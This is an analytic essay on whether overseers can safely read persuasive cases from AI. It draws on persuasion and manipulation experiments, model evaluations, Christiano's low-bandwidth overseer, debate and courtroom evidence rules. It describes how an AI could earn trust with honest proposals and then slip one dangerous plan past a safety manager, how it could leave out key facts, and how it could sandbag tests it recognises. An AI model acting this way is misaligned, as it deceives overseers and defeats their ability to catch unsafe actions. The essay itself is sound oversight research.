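A manager whose job is to review an AI's ten-page proposal has to give it full attention and then make a decision, much like a participant in a paid persuasion experiment. Tadepalli calls these experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention to long, detailed arguments, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source. All of this could also describe a manager reading a new proposal from an AI whose earlier work has been good. The sceptics' main argument, that AI can't get people to listen, therefore offers little reassurance about overseers.

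Suppose, purely for illustration, that a persuasive case made the plant manager 21 percentage points more likely to approve any plan, safe or unsafe. If four in five plans are safe, and each safe approval gains 1 while each unsafe approval loses 10, the manager would gain 0.17 per plan from the extra safe approvals and lose 0.42 from the extra unsafe ones. If each unsafe approval lost only 2, the manager would instead come out ahead by 0.08 per plan. General persuasiveness is therefore dangerous mainly where mistakes cause large losses, even if the AI does not promote bad plans in particular.

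Nobody knows whether the shift would be nearly that large, because all these experiments tested members of the public, mostly on political questions. A safety manager knows the field, answers for the result, and can look at drawings or ask a colleague. Knowledge may help a little. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But both groups were laypeople, and the figures measure the AI's lead over humans, so they are weak evidence of how far an expert would move.

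Political opinions also have no agreed right answer. Someone who moves 10 points towards a policy after hearing 37 claims about it may have learned something or been misled, and the rating is the same either way. The results don't measure whether reading an AI's case makes an overseer better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, and the decision to read depends on that. They do undermine the assumptions that overseers can treat an AI's case like one from a persuasive colleague and that a bit of training would prepare them for it. Eight hours of studying the AI's methods barely improved the debaters' own persuasiveness, and the researchers did not test whether it made them harder to persuade.

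An overseer also knows that the author is an AI, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell their participants. Knowing this might not make the overseer harder to persuade. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which a language model wrote all the messages but some people believed they were chatting with a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI were more persuaded and argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. The topics included whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, which matters little to most people. On immigration policy, Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that presented itself as a human and one that said it was an AI.

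The format may matter more. In the 2025 experiments, people who read a 200-word message from an AI changed their views about two-thirds as much as people who had a conversation with one. The message was shorter than the conversations, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a manager who reads the ten pages and declines to discuss them probably faces less pressure than one who lets the AI answer every doubt. But a manager who declines can't ask the AI whether the sensors share any parts.

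Waiting might also help. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments of 2026 five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. An overseer can rarely wait that long, and neither follow-up measured the effect after a day or a week. People may also forget the useful facts. But if a change doesn't need a quick decision, the manager could write down the facts, check them, and decide some weeks later from the notes alone.

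### Forecasts of much stronger persuasion

Some people expect AI to become far more persuasive than anything in these experiments. Tadepalli quotes a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of the people they work for, could use persuasion to influence their auditors.

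The more worrying forecasts describe months of work with an AI adviser rather than a 14-minute argument with a stranger. The adviser has been right throughout, often when the person it advises was wrong, and it also summarises reports, drafts colleagues' memos and finds counterarguments on request. If it told one important lie, several apparently independent sources might support the lie because they all relied in some way on the same AI. The experiments barely test this. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective.

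One objection is that leaders have always relied on experts who exaggerate the importance of their own field, and have usually coped. They coped partly because they could compare advisers and still did much of the thinking themselves. Both would be harder if a few similar models did most of the advising. Kalla's experiment gives some reassurance about slow influence, since eight weeks of quiet argument from a chatbot had almost no effect. But the chatbot argued only when the topic happened to come up, and it had no control over what else people read.

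Reading each case carefully would not protect the manager from an adviser like this, because the manager's trust would come from the earlier cases. An AI trying to get one dangerous change approved could make fifty honest proposals first. The manager would check them, find them sound, and have less and less reason to check the next one.

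## Tests of whether models manipulate people

The persuasion contests counted every change of mind, whether sound evidence or a trick caused it. Tests for manipulation measure both the means and the result. A model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative means, such as inventing a deadline or making someone feel guilty. Its efficacy is how much talking to it changes what people believe or do. The chemical plant's safety manager has reason to care about both. Frequent tricks that never work mostly waste time, but even an AI that rarely tries them could get an unsafe plan approved if they usually work.

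### An experiment with 10,101 people

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments that measured both. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which was stronger but had more side effects.

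The researchers then split them into three groups of roughly equal size. The first group exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The second group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone or make things up. The third group used no AI and read short, one-sided arguments on flip cards.

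Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition, staking a bonus payment on their investment plan or giving up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end. A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the side that the model or cards favoured. It counted as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

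The results are odds ratios, which compare each model with the cards. In finance, 269 people strengthened their belief after talking to the model with no instruction to manipulate and 376 did not, which gives odds of 0.72. With the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second, before rounding, gives a ratio of 3.53. A ratio above 1 means the model had more effect than the cards, and a ratio below 1 means it had less. An asterisk marks results that could easily be chance.

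| Outcome | Policy, told to manipulate | Policy, not told | Finance, told to manipulate | Finance, not told | Health, told to manipulate | Health, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | 1.04* | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | 0.79* |
| Signed petition or asked for advice | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.20* | 1.16* | 1.07* | 1.05* |
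| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.38 | 1.16* | 1.02* |

The model changed people's behavior much less than their beliefs. In finance, about 61% of people who talked to the model staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

The 0.73 in health is the odd result, since the model with no instruction to manipulate strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information it had been given. Participants found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance. But the health cards, which took the form of focus group reviews, were also unusually effective. They strengthened beliefs in 58% of the people whose beliefs could be strengthened, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The same model strengthened beliefs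 in 50% of such people in health and 42% in finance, so by this measure it had more effect in health, although it flipped far fewer opinions there (41% against 62%).

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, reports that the AI was least effective on health. That ranking is relative to the cards, so it partly reflects how persuasive the cards were. This matters for refusal because an overseer who won't read the AI's case will usually read something else, such as a contractor's memo, and a one-sided memo can sometimes sway people more than a chatbot does.

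Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed clearly from those in the UK or the US. On health and policy, for instance, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act. A company that tested its AI only on British office workers would therefore learn little about how the AI affects plant managers in Gujarat.

### Why propensity doesn't predict efficacy

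To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight tactics. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on sources such as the news media, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

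The instruction therefore more than tripled the rate of manipulation but hardly changed the outcome. On policy, the model flipped 49% of opposing opinions with the instruction and 46% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Across all three subjects, the instruction made a clear difference in only three of twelve comparisons, two of them in health. Someone who compared the two versions by counting manipulative replies would have thought the instructed one far more dangerous, even though they were about equally persuasive on policy.

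One reason is that some tactics may not work. People were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, though, and a model may appeal to guilt mainly when people are already resisting.

Efficacy includes the effect of fair argument as well as manipulation, which is why the researchers also call it "persuasive efficacy." A model that changed many minds with good evidence and no tricks would score high on efficacy and zero on propensity.

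The propensity score has a larger gap for someone in the manager's position, because the eight tactics don't include leaving out a relevant fact. The checking model would not flag ten pages that describe the false alarms accurately but leave out the shared pipe.

The count is rough even for the eight tactics. The checking model agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary people only 57.3% of the time on a set of harder cases. The experts also disagreed with ordinary people on these harder cases.

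Much of the manipulation seems to come from giving the model a side to argue. The researchers also ran conversations between the model and simulated people. When the model was only helping someone decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. The rate was 22.3% when it had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, and 64.5% with the instruction. The model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, so the exact figures may not carry over. But the results give an overseer a reason to have a plan assessed by an AI that gains nothing from the plan's approval.

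### When one choice is clearly worse

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people ended up deciding badly, which the persuasion contests and the Google DeepMind experiments can't show. In each scenario, one of four options was best and the other three were harmful in different ways. The study randomly assigned 233 people to scenarios about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each person worked through three scenarios, rating the options before and after at least ten turns of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

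Each participant was assigned one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first was a neutral assistant. The second had a secret target: it was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of two other options and none for the best one. The third had the same target plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. All three versions received a description of the participant's personality.

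| Share of decisions | Neutral | Secret target | Secret target and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the secret target. The first row also includes people who switched from one harmful option to another.)

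The list of strategies did not raise these shares above their level with the secret goal alone, which again suggests that using more manipulative techniques does not necessarily increase influence.

Everyone rated the options before the conversation, so the experiment also shows roughly what they would have chosen alone. People shopping with the secretly motivated assistant initially gave the best product an average of 6.4 out of 10 and the target product 5.5. Afterwards the scores were 5.8 and 7.0, so they would have chosen better without consulting it. With the neutral assistant, the best product's score rose from 6.2 to 7.2, so those people gained by listening. The manager faces the same trade-off with the ten pages, and participants had no obvious sign of which assistant they had. Among people whose assistant had only the secret target, 87% found it helpful and 13% mentioned signs of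 an ulterior motive in open comments. When the assistant also had the strategies, the figures were 79% and 29%.

The purchases were imaginary, and the products had no brands or names that a shopper could look up. A manager who had the plant's drawings and was worried about an explosion would probably be harder to mislead. But GPT-4o is more than two years old, and Sabour and colleagues made it manipulative with only a prompt.

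### What developers test before release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for severe risks from its most advanced models, sets a danger level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. The definition doesn't quantify "substantially", and Google calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation is so new. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches the danger level. If a model crosses the alert threshold but Google judges it still far from dangerous, the response may include moving the threshold.

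The framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses the model to manipulate other people. A model at the danger level needs safeguards and a documented safety case before Google releases it to the public, but this requirement doesn't cover internal use. A model that misled Google's own staff about its work would fall under a separate threshold for stealth and awareness of its situation. That threshold is defined by whether the model could get around basic oversight, with no mention of persuasion.

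Google tests a new model before its first release and repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they have become materially more capable, which it judges from measures such as size and general benchmark scores. But changes in later training can make a model noticeably more persuasive, as the two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 persuasion experiments showed, and such an update might not prompt a new test.

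Other developers rely on much simpler tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results from MakeMeSay, a game devised by OpenAI in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword within 15 turns, without using the word or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older Grok model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concludes that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion because it did badly at "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark". This inference is weak because getting another model to say a word has little in common with making an unsafe plan look safe. An overseer learns more from the card's finding that Grok 4.20 contradicted its own beliefs on 27% of questions that pressured it to lie, down from 43% for Grok 4.

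No people took part in the codeword game. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that automated tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that the effect of those arguments depends on the reader, the reader's existing beliefs and the setting. The institute therefore treats randomised trials with people as the best evidence, and has run them with nearly 100,000 participants.

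Outside researchers also test whether models agree to persuade people of harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never agreed on subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Six months earlier, even the most cautious model tested had tried to persuade in about a quarter of clearly harmful cases. Developers can evidently train models not to do this. But a model that refuses to recruit for extremists may still oversell its own engineering work, which no one would flag as a harmful topic.

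A model may also try to persuade people outside the experiment. In summer 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to persuade an outside software maintainer.

### What the tests leave out

All these tests are too short to detect an adviser that earns trust with fifty honest proposals and misuses it on the next. The conversations had minimums of five and ten turns, and the codeword game stops at fifteen. Gausen describes longer studies of AI companions, in which people sought more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less. Those studies concern emotional attachment, though, and a manager's trust in a reliable colleague may develop differently. King lists other gaps that Google DeepMind hopes to fill, including deeply held beliefs, audio and video, and AI agents that can act as well as talk.

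The targets were also ordinary members of the public, most of them recruited online. In the contests with expert persuaders, the experts did the persuading, so those contests don't show how well experts resist persuasion. Expertise might protect a safety manager from a false claim about pressure sensors, or make the manager overconfident about spotting one. A developer could test this by giving engineers AI-written arguments for plans with known faults, though that would cost far more than a codeword game.

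Finally, a model might hide its abilities during tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledges that the model could also have detected tests without mentioning them. Telling a model to manipulate as hard as it can doesn't prevent this, because the model can deliberately do the job badly.

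## An overseer who sees only a few words at a time

A model that hides its abilities can pass every test its developer sets, so one way to rely less on such tests is to test the reader instead. If the AI can send the chemical plant's safety manager only messages from a fixed list, the plant can try the messages on the manager beforehand and remove any that lead to bad decisions. Earlier writers suggested limiting "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, to short answers for much the same reason.

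Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, worked out a particularly strict version of this idea in *Universality and security amplification*. He was looking for a way to train very capable AIs on human judgement without passing on its weaknesses. Researchers call someone who works under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer: they see only inputs drawn from a small, checkable set. A high-bandwidth overseer, like the manager who spends an afternoon on the AI's ten pages, can read whatever fits into the time available, perhaps 15 minutes or a day.

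### Why adding readers doesn't help

The proposal is part of a training method called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. Developers then train a new AI to produce the same answers more quickly. The process repeats with the new AI as the assistant. The final AI acts roughly like a huge group of copies of that person working on one problem.

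A majority vote protects such a group well against random lapses. If each of three copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is about three in a trillion. But an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will probably persuade the others too. Christiano calls this an attack, meaning a series of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. It might be a misleading philosophical argument, a threat, or a strange input that exploits a quirk of the human mind. A corrupted copy could also pass the attack on to the rest of the group.

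Ordinary committees have a milder version of the problem. Having three managers read the same ten pages protects a plant if one of them is tired or careless, but does much less if the argument would convince all three.

### Passing content on unread

Under Christiano's scheme, no copy reads the whole input. Each receives a short message with placeholders, such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?", and can pass the contents of a placeholder to another copy without reading them.

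Suppose the group has to decide whether the plant's new shutdown rule is safe. One copy sees only "Is rule [r] safe?" and asks which components the rule relies on. Another sees "Do any two items on list [m] share a component?" and gives the pairs to other copies. A third looks up one line of the plant's drawings and reports that sensor 1 connects to pipe 14. A fourth reports that sensor 2 also connects to pipe 14. A fifth sees "pipe 14, pipe 14" and answers "same". The group has found the shared pipe without any copy reading about the eleven false alarms.

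This succeeds because one copy asked about shared components and the drawings held the answer. If the facts came from the AI, it could still lie, since a false "no" is as short as a true one. The limit protects the overseer's judgement but doesn't ensure that the answers are true. The method also doesn't protect overseers from the AI they are training, so developers would need another way to check that AI.

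Splitting up an argument leaves a similar gap. Copies that each check one step can reject an inference that seemed sound only because of the rhetoric around it, but they won't notice that page one leaves something out unless another copy is assigned to look for omissions.

To say when splitting helps, Christiano needs a measure of how complex a question is, and uses the chance µ(Q) that a well-meaning person picking questions at random would come up with question Q. Its complexity in bits is then

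k(Q) = −log₂ µ(Q)

so a question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits. The hope is that even the simplest attack is more complex than the basic questions at which splitting stops. The group could then break any dangerous input into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

The pieces also have to be simpler than the question they came from. Christiano supposes that, half the time, the person picking at random chooses a piece of some other random question. If questions split into N pieces each, then a piece Q′ that could have come from Q₁, Q₂ and so on has a probability of at least

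µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N

and is simpler than the original if the original makes up less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 pieces, someone who saw only one piece must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole question. "Do these two components share a pipe?" could come from the review of almost any plan, so it should pass easily. Christiano is sure that this isn't quite the right definition and expects someone to find a better one.

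### How much the overseer may see

Christiano feels "pretty safe" assuming that 100 million (10⁸) queries won't include an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, feels "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. Both numbers are guesses, but Christiano gives a reason for the lower one. A person who generates and tries a query every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people get through 2 million. People searching deliberately might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. With a 50-fold advantage, a year's work by ten people would be equivalent to 100 million random queries.

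Christiano's figures count queries sampled at random, but later discussions often treat them as the size of a fixed set of permitted inputs. The two are related, because at most 10⁸ different queries can each have a probability of one in 10⁸ or more. But random sampling is a poor way to check a fixed set. A query with a probability of one in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of never turning up in 10⁸ samples, and a hostile AI would need only one query that everybody had missed. Checking every item on a list of 10⁸ at Christiano's rate would take 500 people one year, which a large AI company could afford, but nobody could check a list of 10³⁰.

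Choosing one item from a set of 10⁸ takes about 27 bits of information, and choosing one from 10³⁰ takes about 100. The table shows roughly how much an overseer could see within each limit.

| Type of input | 27 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 21 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of ordinary English | about 5 | about 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

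Some accounts of the proposal give 10 to 38 words for ordinary English, which implies only 2.6 bits per word. That is probably too low. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries very roughly one bit per letter when the reader can use the preceding text to predict the next letter. At that rate, a word carries about 5 bits, which gives the 5 and 20 words in the table. Shannon also estimated 2.62 bits per letter based only on how common each word is, so the higher word counts may come from mistaking bits per letter for bits per word.

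Either way, the limit is extremely tight. The AI's ten pages might contain 5,000 words, or 25,000 bits. But the most important fact in the case, "two sensors share a pipe", is only five words long and could just about fit.

The permitted inputs can be long, provided the number of possible inputs is small enough. A form with 26 yes-or-no questions has about 67 million possible sets of answers, so a manager could read a completed form of several pages and stay under 10⁸. The plant would write the questions, and the AI would only tick boxes. But the limit covers everything that one reader sees, because a human manager remembers earlier messages, while copies of an AI can start afresh with each one. Four 27-bit messages add up to more than 100 bits, so an AI that could send the manager one short message after another would soon be in the range that worries Christiano.

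### Replacing the overseer with a table

If the set of inputs is finite and each copy of the overseer starts afresh, someone could record the overseer's answer to every input in a table and use the table instead. A table of 10⁸ answers at 100 bytes each would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. So anyone who doubts that a computer could assess a reactor by repeatedly consulting this table should also doubt that a group of low-bandwidth overseers could.

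Christiano sees this as partly an attraction. If the table were enough to build up reasoning of any level of sophistication, researchers would have found a small core of reasoning that they could study and check. Assuming that amplification works well at all, Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core that people understand, and about a 50% chance that it will use a messy core learned from humans.

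The drawback is that people know much more than they can put into small questions and answers. Christiano borrows an example from the researcher Wei Dai, in which a good translator can't list the rules they follow and has to see a whole sentence to use what they know. If no copy may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough splitting, the group may know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. An experienced safety manager would also lose the ability to look at a pressure chart and feel that something is wrong.

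Christiano answers that the group can learn to use outside information, including human experts. It could ask a translator to translate the sentence, or ask the manager about the chart. This brings back some of the risk, since somebody has to look at the whole chart, but Christiano hopes to keep that risk separate from the AI's training.

### Recognising a picture from single pixels

A judge who can look at only one pixel of a photograph may still be able to settle a dispute about what it shows, even though recognising a cat seems to need the kind of knowledge that is lost when a task is split into small pieces. Suppose two players disagree about whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears. When challenged, that player says that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and then makes smaller and smaller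 claims until the dispute is about a single pixel, which the judge can look at. If each exchange halves the disputed area, 20 exchanges are enough to get from a million pixels to one.

This is a form of debate, which is meant to narrow a dispute to one point that a judge can check. Amplification would use the same steps in reverse, combining answers about pixels into answers about lines, then ears, and finally the animal. OpenAI tested a computer version in which the judge saw only a few pixels chosen by the debaters. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later version in which the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells.

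People who have played a few informal rounds thought the honest player could win quite easily. That is encouraging for telling cats from dogs, because people can say how they differ, but less so for photographs of two people who look alike. Most of us can tell such people apart without being able to say how, so the honest player might have no smaller claim to make. An overseer may likewise sense that an argument is too slick without being able to say why.

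### Whether the method could work in practice

Wei Dai's translation example applies more broadly, because a helpful assistant draws on the same kind of unspoken knowledge to interpret a request, notice that it is ambiguous and judge what the person would object to. A system whose overseer sees only fragments would take requests too literally. If asked to make money, it might secretly break into a bank, because nothing in any fragment indicated that this was wrong. The system could learn to avoid such mistakes from outside experts, but the original problem applies to them too, since large pieces of content could corrupt them and small pieces would keep them from using what they know.

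Defenders reply that robbing the bank would be a mistake, and that a system which isn't trying to deceive or disempower anyone can learn to avoid mistakes as it gets more capable. They add that the limit applies only to what overseers see on the job, so overseers could first train for years, study a manual written by safety researchers and practise on attempts to trick them. But an hour on each of 10⁸ inputs would take about 50,000 working years, so most answers would have to be quick. Defenders also assume that good intentions survive when the work is split up, which is disputed because having them may also take unspoken knowledge.

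The group can also go wrong even when every member behaves well. In Christiano's example, one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behavior is best according to those values?" The second copy then pursues a rough summary of the user's wishes as if it were exact, even though both questions seem harmless. At the plant, the summary might be "fewer false alarms", which a shutdown system that never stops the reactor would satisfy. Asking "Given our best guess about what the manager wants, what should we do?" would be safer, because one sensible answer is to check with the manager. Christiano thinks overseers would need a better theory of which questions are dangerous.

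One researcher who likes amplification in general thinks a low-bandwidth overseer is unlikely to be competitive. Developers who let their overseers read normally would probably get more capable AIs sooner, and few companies would give that up. The researcher would rather let overseers see large inputs and filter out the dangerous ones. Summaries are a looser restriction of this kind. But a filter has to recognise attacks that nobody has seen before, while people can check a small set of inputs in advance. Researchers have published little on Christiano's scheme in recent years, and Christiano came to think that splitting up questions this way couldn't work on its own, though the general approach still seemed plausible.

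Such a restrictive method could still be worthwhile for a few decisions with very high stakes. If four in five plans are safe and an unsafe plan does 100 times as much harm as a safe one does good, a method that approves only 30% of safe plans is still better than rejecting everything, provided it approves fewer than 1.2% of unsafe ones. A checklist might achieve that where the main dangers are well known, but not where nobody thought to list the danger.

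### Admitting AI output without judging its content

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes another way to restrict what reaches reviewers without anyone reading it first. The proposal concerns patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit documents and AI makes them easy to write. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

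Naito argues that an office can't solve this by judging which submissions deserve attention. If an AI makes that judgement, its errors enter the process, and if people make it, they use up the reviewing time that filtering was supposed to save. Anyone who wants to filter an AI's arguments faces the same dilemma, except that human filterers also risk being persuaded. Naito instead proposes scoring applications by counting their contents, so one with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 citations scores higher than one with 3 claims and 10 pages. The office would cap the total score it admits for review, and anything over the cap would take a slower route, such as a waiting period tied to the applicant's identity.

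A cap is needed because reviewers can review every submission properly only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L the time each one needs and C the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once delays the overload by only 2.6 years. In simulations based on assumed figures, overload came a median of three years later with the cap than with stronger review alone. That advantage disappeared in most runs if the cap's effect wore off within about six years, and Naito presents the scheme as a way to gain time.

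Christiano's limit and Naito's cap both work without anyone having to recognise a bad argument, but they protect different things. Naito's reviewers still read each admitted document in full, so a short and thoroughly misleading case would score low and be admitted. The cap preserves reviewers' time to check it. That time matters because, as Naito notes, patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

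The scheme isn't meant for a plant with one AI and a fixed staff, because the plant can decide for itself how many proposals to accept. It would still need to set a limit. If the AI sent the manager a hundred ten-page cases a week and each took an hour to read, the manager would have to approve or reject most of them without reading them properly.

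## Courts that keep evidence from the jury

Courts have kept persuasive evidence from jurors for centuries, usually by having a judge read it first and decide whether the jury may hear it. Christiano and Naito, by contrast, don't rely on someone reading the material first.

### What the law keeps out

Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value. Crushendo's *FRE 403 Excluding the Prejudicial, Confusing*, a study guide, gives the example of a murder trial in which nobody disputes the cause of death. The judge may exclude a 15th graphic autopsy photo because it would shock the jurors and tell them very little.

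Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tempts people to decide for a bad reason, such as anger or fear. Damaging one side isn't enough, or judges would have to exclude confessions, as *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out. The rule also favours admitting evidence. North Carolina has a rule with the same name and purpose, and the UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* (2021) advises judges there to consider, before excluding evidence, whether a milder remedy, such as an instruction to the jury, would be enough. For AI overseers, the same preference would suit decisions about a chemical plant's maintenance schedule better than decisions about its emergency shutdown system, where one wrong approval could do 100 times as much harm as a right one does good.

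Courts screen expert witnesses more strictly than ordinary ones. *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023) explains that ordinary witnesses may normally testify only to facts they have observed, while experts may also give opinions, which jurors often can't check. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), two families blamed an anti-nausea drug for their children's birth defects, and some of their experts had reanalysed published studies that had found no link. The Supreme Court used the case to make the trial judge a "gatekeeper" who must ensure that expert testimony is relevant and reliable (National Academies, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, 2011). The judge examines the expert's method, including its known error rate, and leaves the conclusion to the jury. An appeals court later rejected the families' experts under the new test.

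Judges also may not discuss the substance of a case privately with one side. If a lawyer emails the judge to explain why the other side's expert is wrong, the judge has to tell the other side what the email said and let them respond. Exceptions cover matters such as scheduling, and settlement talks if both sides agree. The rule stops only one-sided persuasion, since the lawyer can still make the same argument in open court. A similar rule at the plant would let the AI argue in a shared log, where engineers could answer it, but not in private messages to the safety manager.

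These rules don't normally stop a party from presenting a case, so they are a better precedent for filtering an AI's arguments than for refusing to read any of them.

### Jurors who have already heard

Sometimes a witness says something the jury shouldn't hear, and the judge tells the jurors to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored. Instructions to ignore the evidence did not eliminate the effect, though jurors may comply better if the judge gives a reason.

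How well jurors ignore evidence can depend heavily on the reason they are given for ignoring it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment in which students read about a weak murder case. Without a recording of an incriminating phone call, 24% voted to convict. When the judge admitted the recording, 79% did. When the judge told them to ignore it because the police had no warrant, 55% still voted to convict, but when the judge said the recording was inaudible, the figure fell back to 24%. People seem much less able or willing to discard evidence they think is true than evidence they think is worthless. A manager trying to ignore an AI's accurate but slanted case is closer to the students who were told about the missing warrant.

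Telling jurors to ignore evidence may even make them give it more weight. In an early experiment with 30 mock juries, those that heard a careless driver had insurance awarded an average of $37,000, while those that the judge also told to ignore the insurance awarded an average of $46,000. With so few juries, the difference could be due to chance, and later studies disagree about whether the effect is real.

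*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) tested this more recently by having 1,432 Americans judge a deliberately ambiguous case about a theft from an employer's safe. Mentioning the defendant's past convictions made no detectable difference, though the researchers tried several versions. An illegal recording of the defendant admitting the theft raised the rate of guilty verdicts from about 56% to 94% (percentages converted from odds). A plain instruction to ignore the recording brought the rate down to 82%, and explaining that the recording violated the defendant's rights brought it down to 83%. Telling people that disregarding it would be hard and asking them to make an effort worked better, bringing the rate down to 75%.

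Engel and colleagues also offered some participants 50 cents for reaching the same verdict as most people who hadn't heard the recording. Most of those people had voted guilty, so a guilty verdict earned the bonus. About 75% of the participants offered the bonus voted guilty, but because of the payment, this isn't clear evidence of another failure to ignore the recording.

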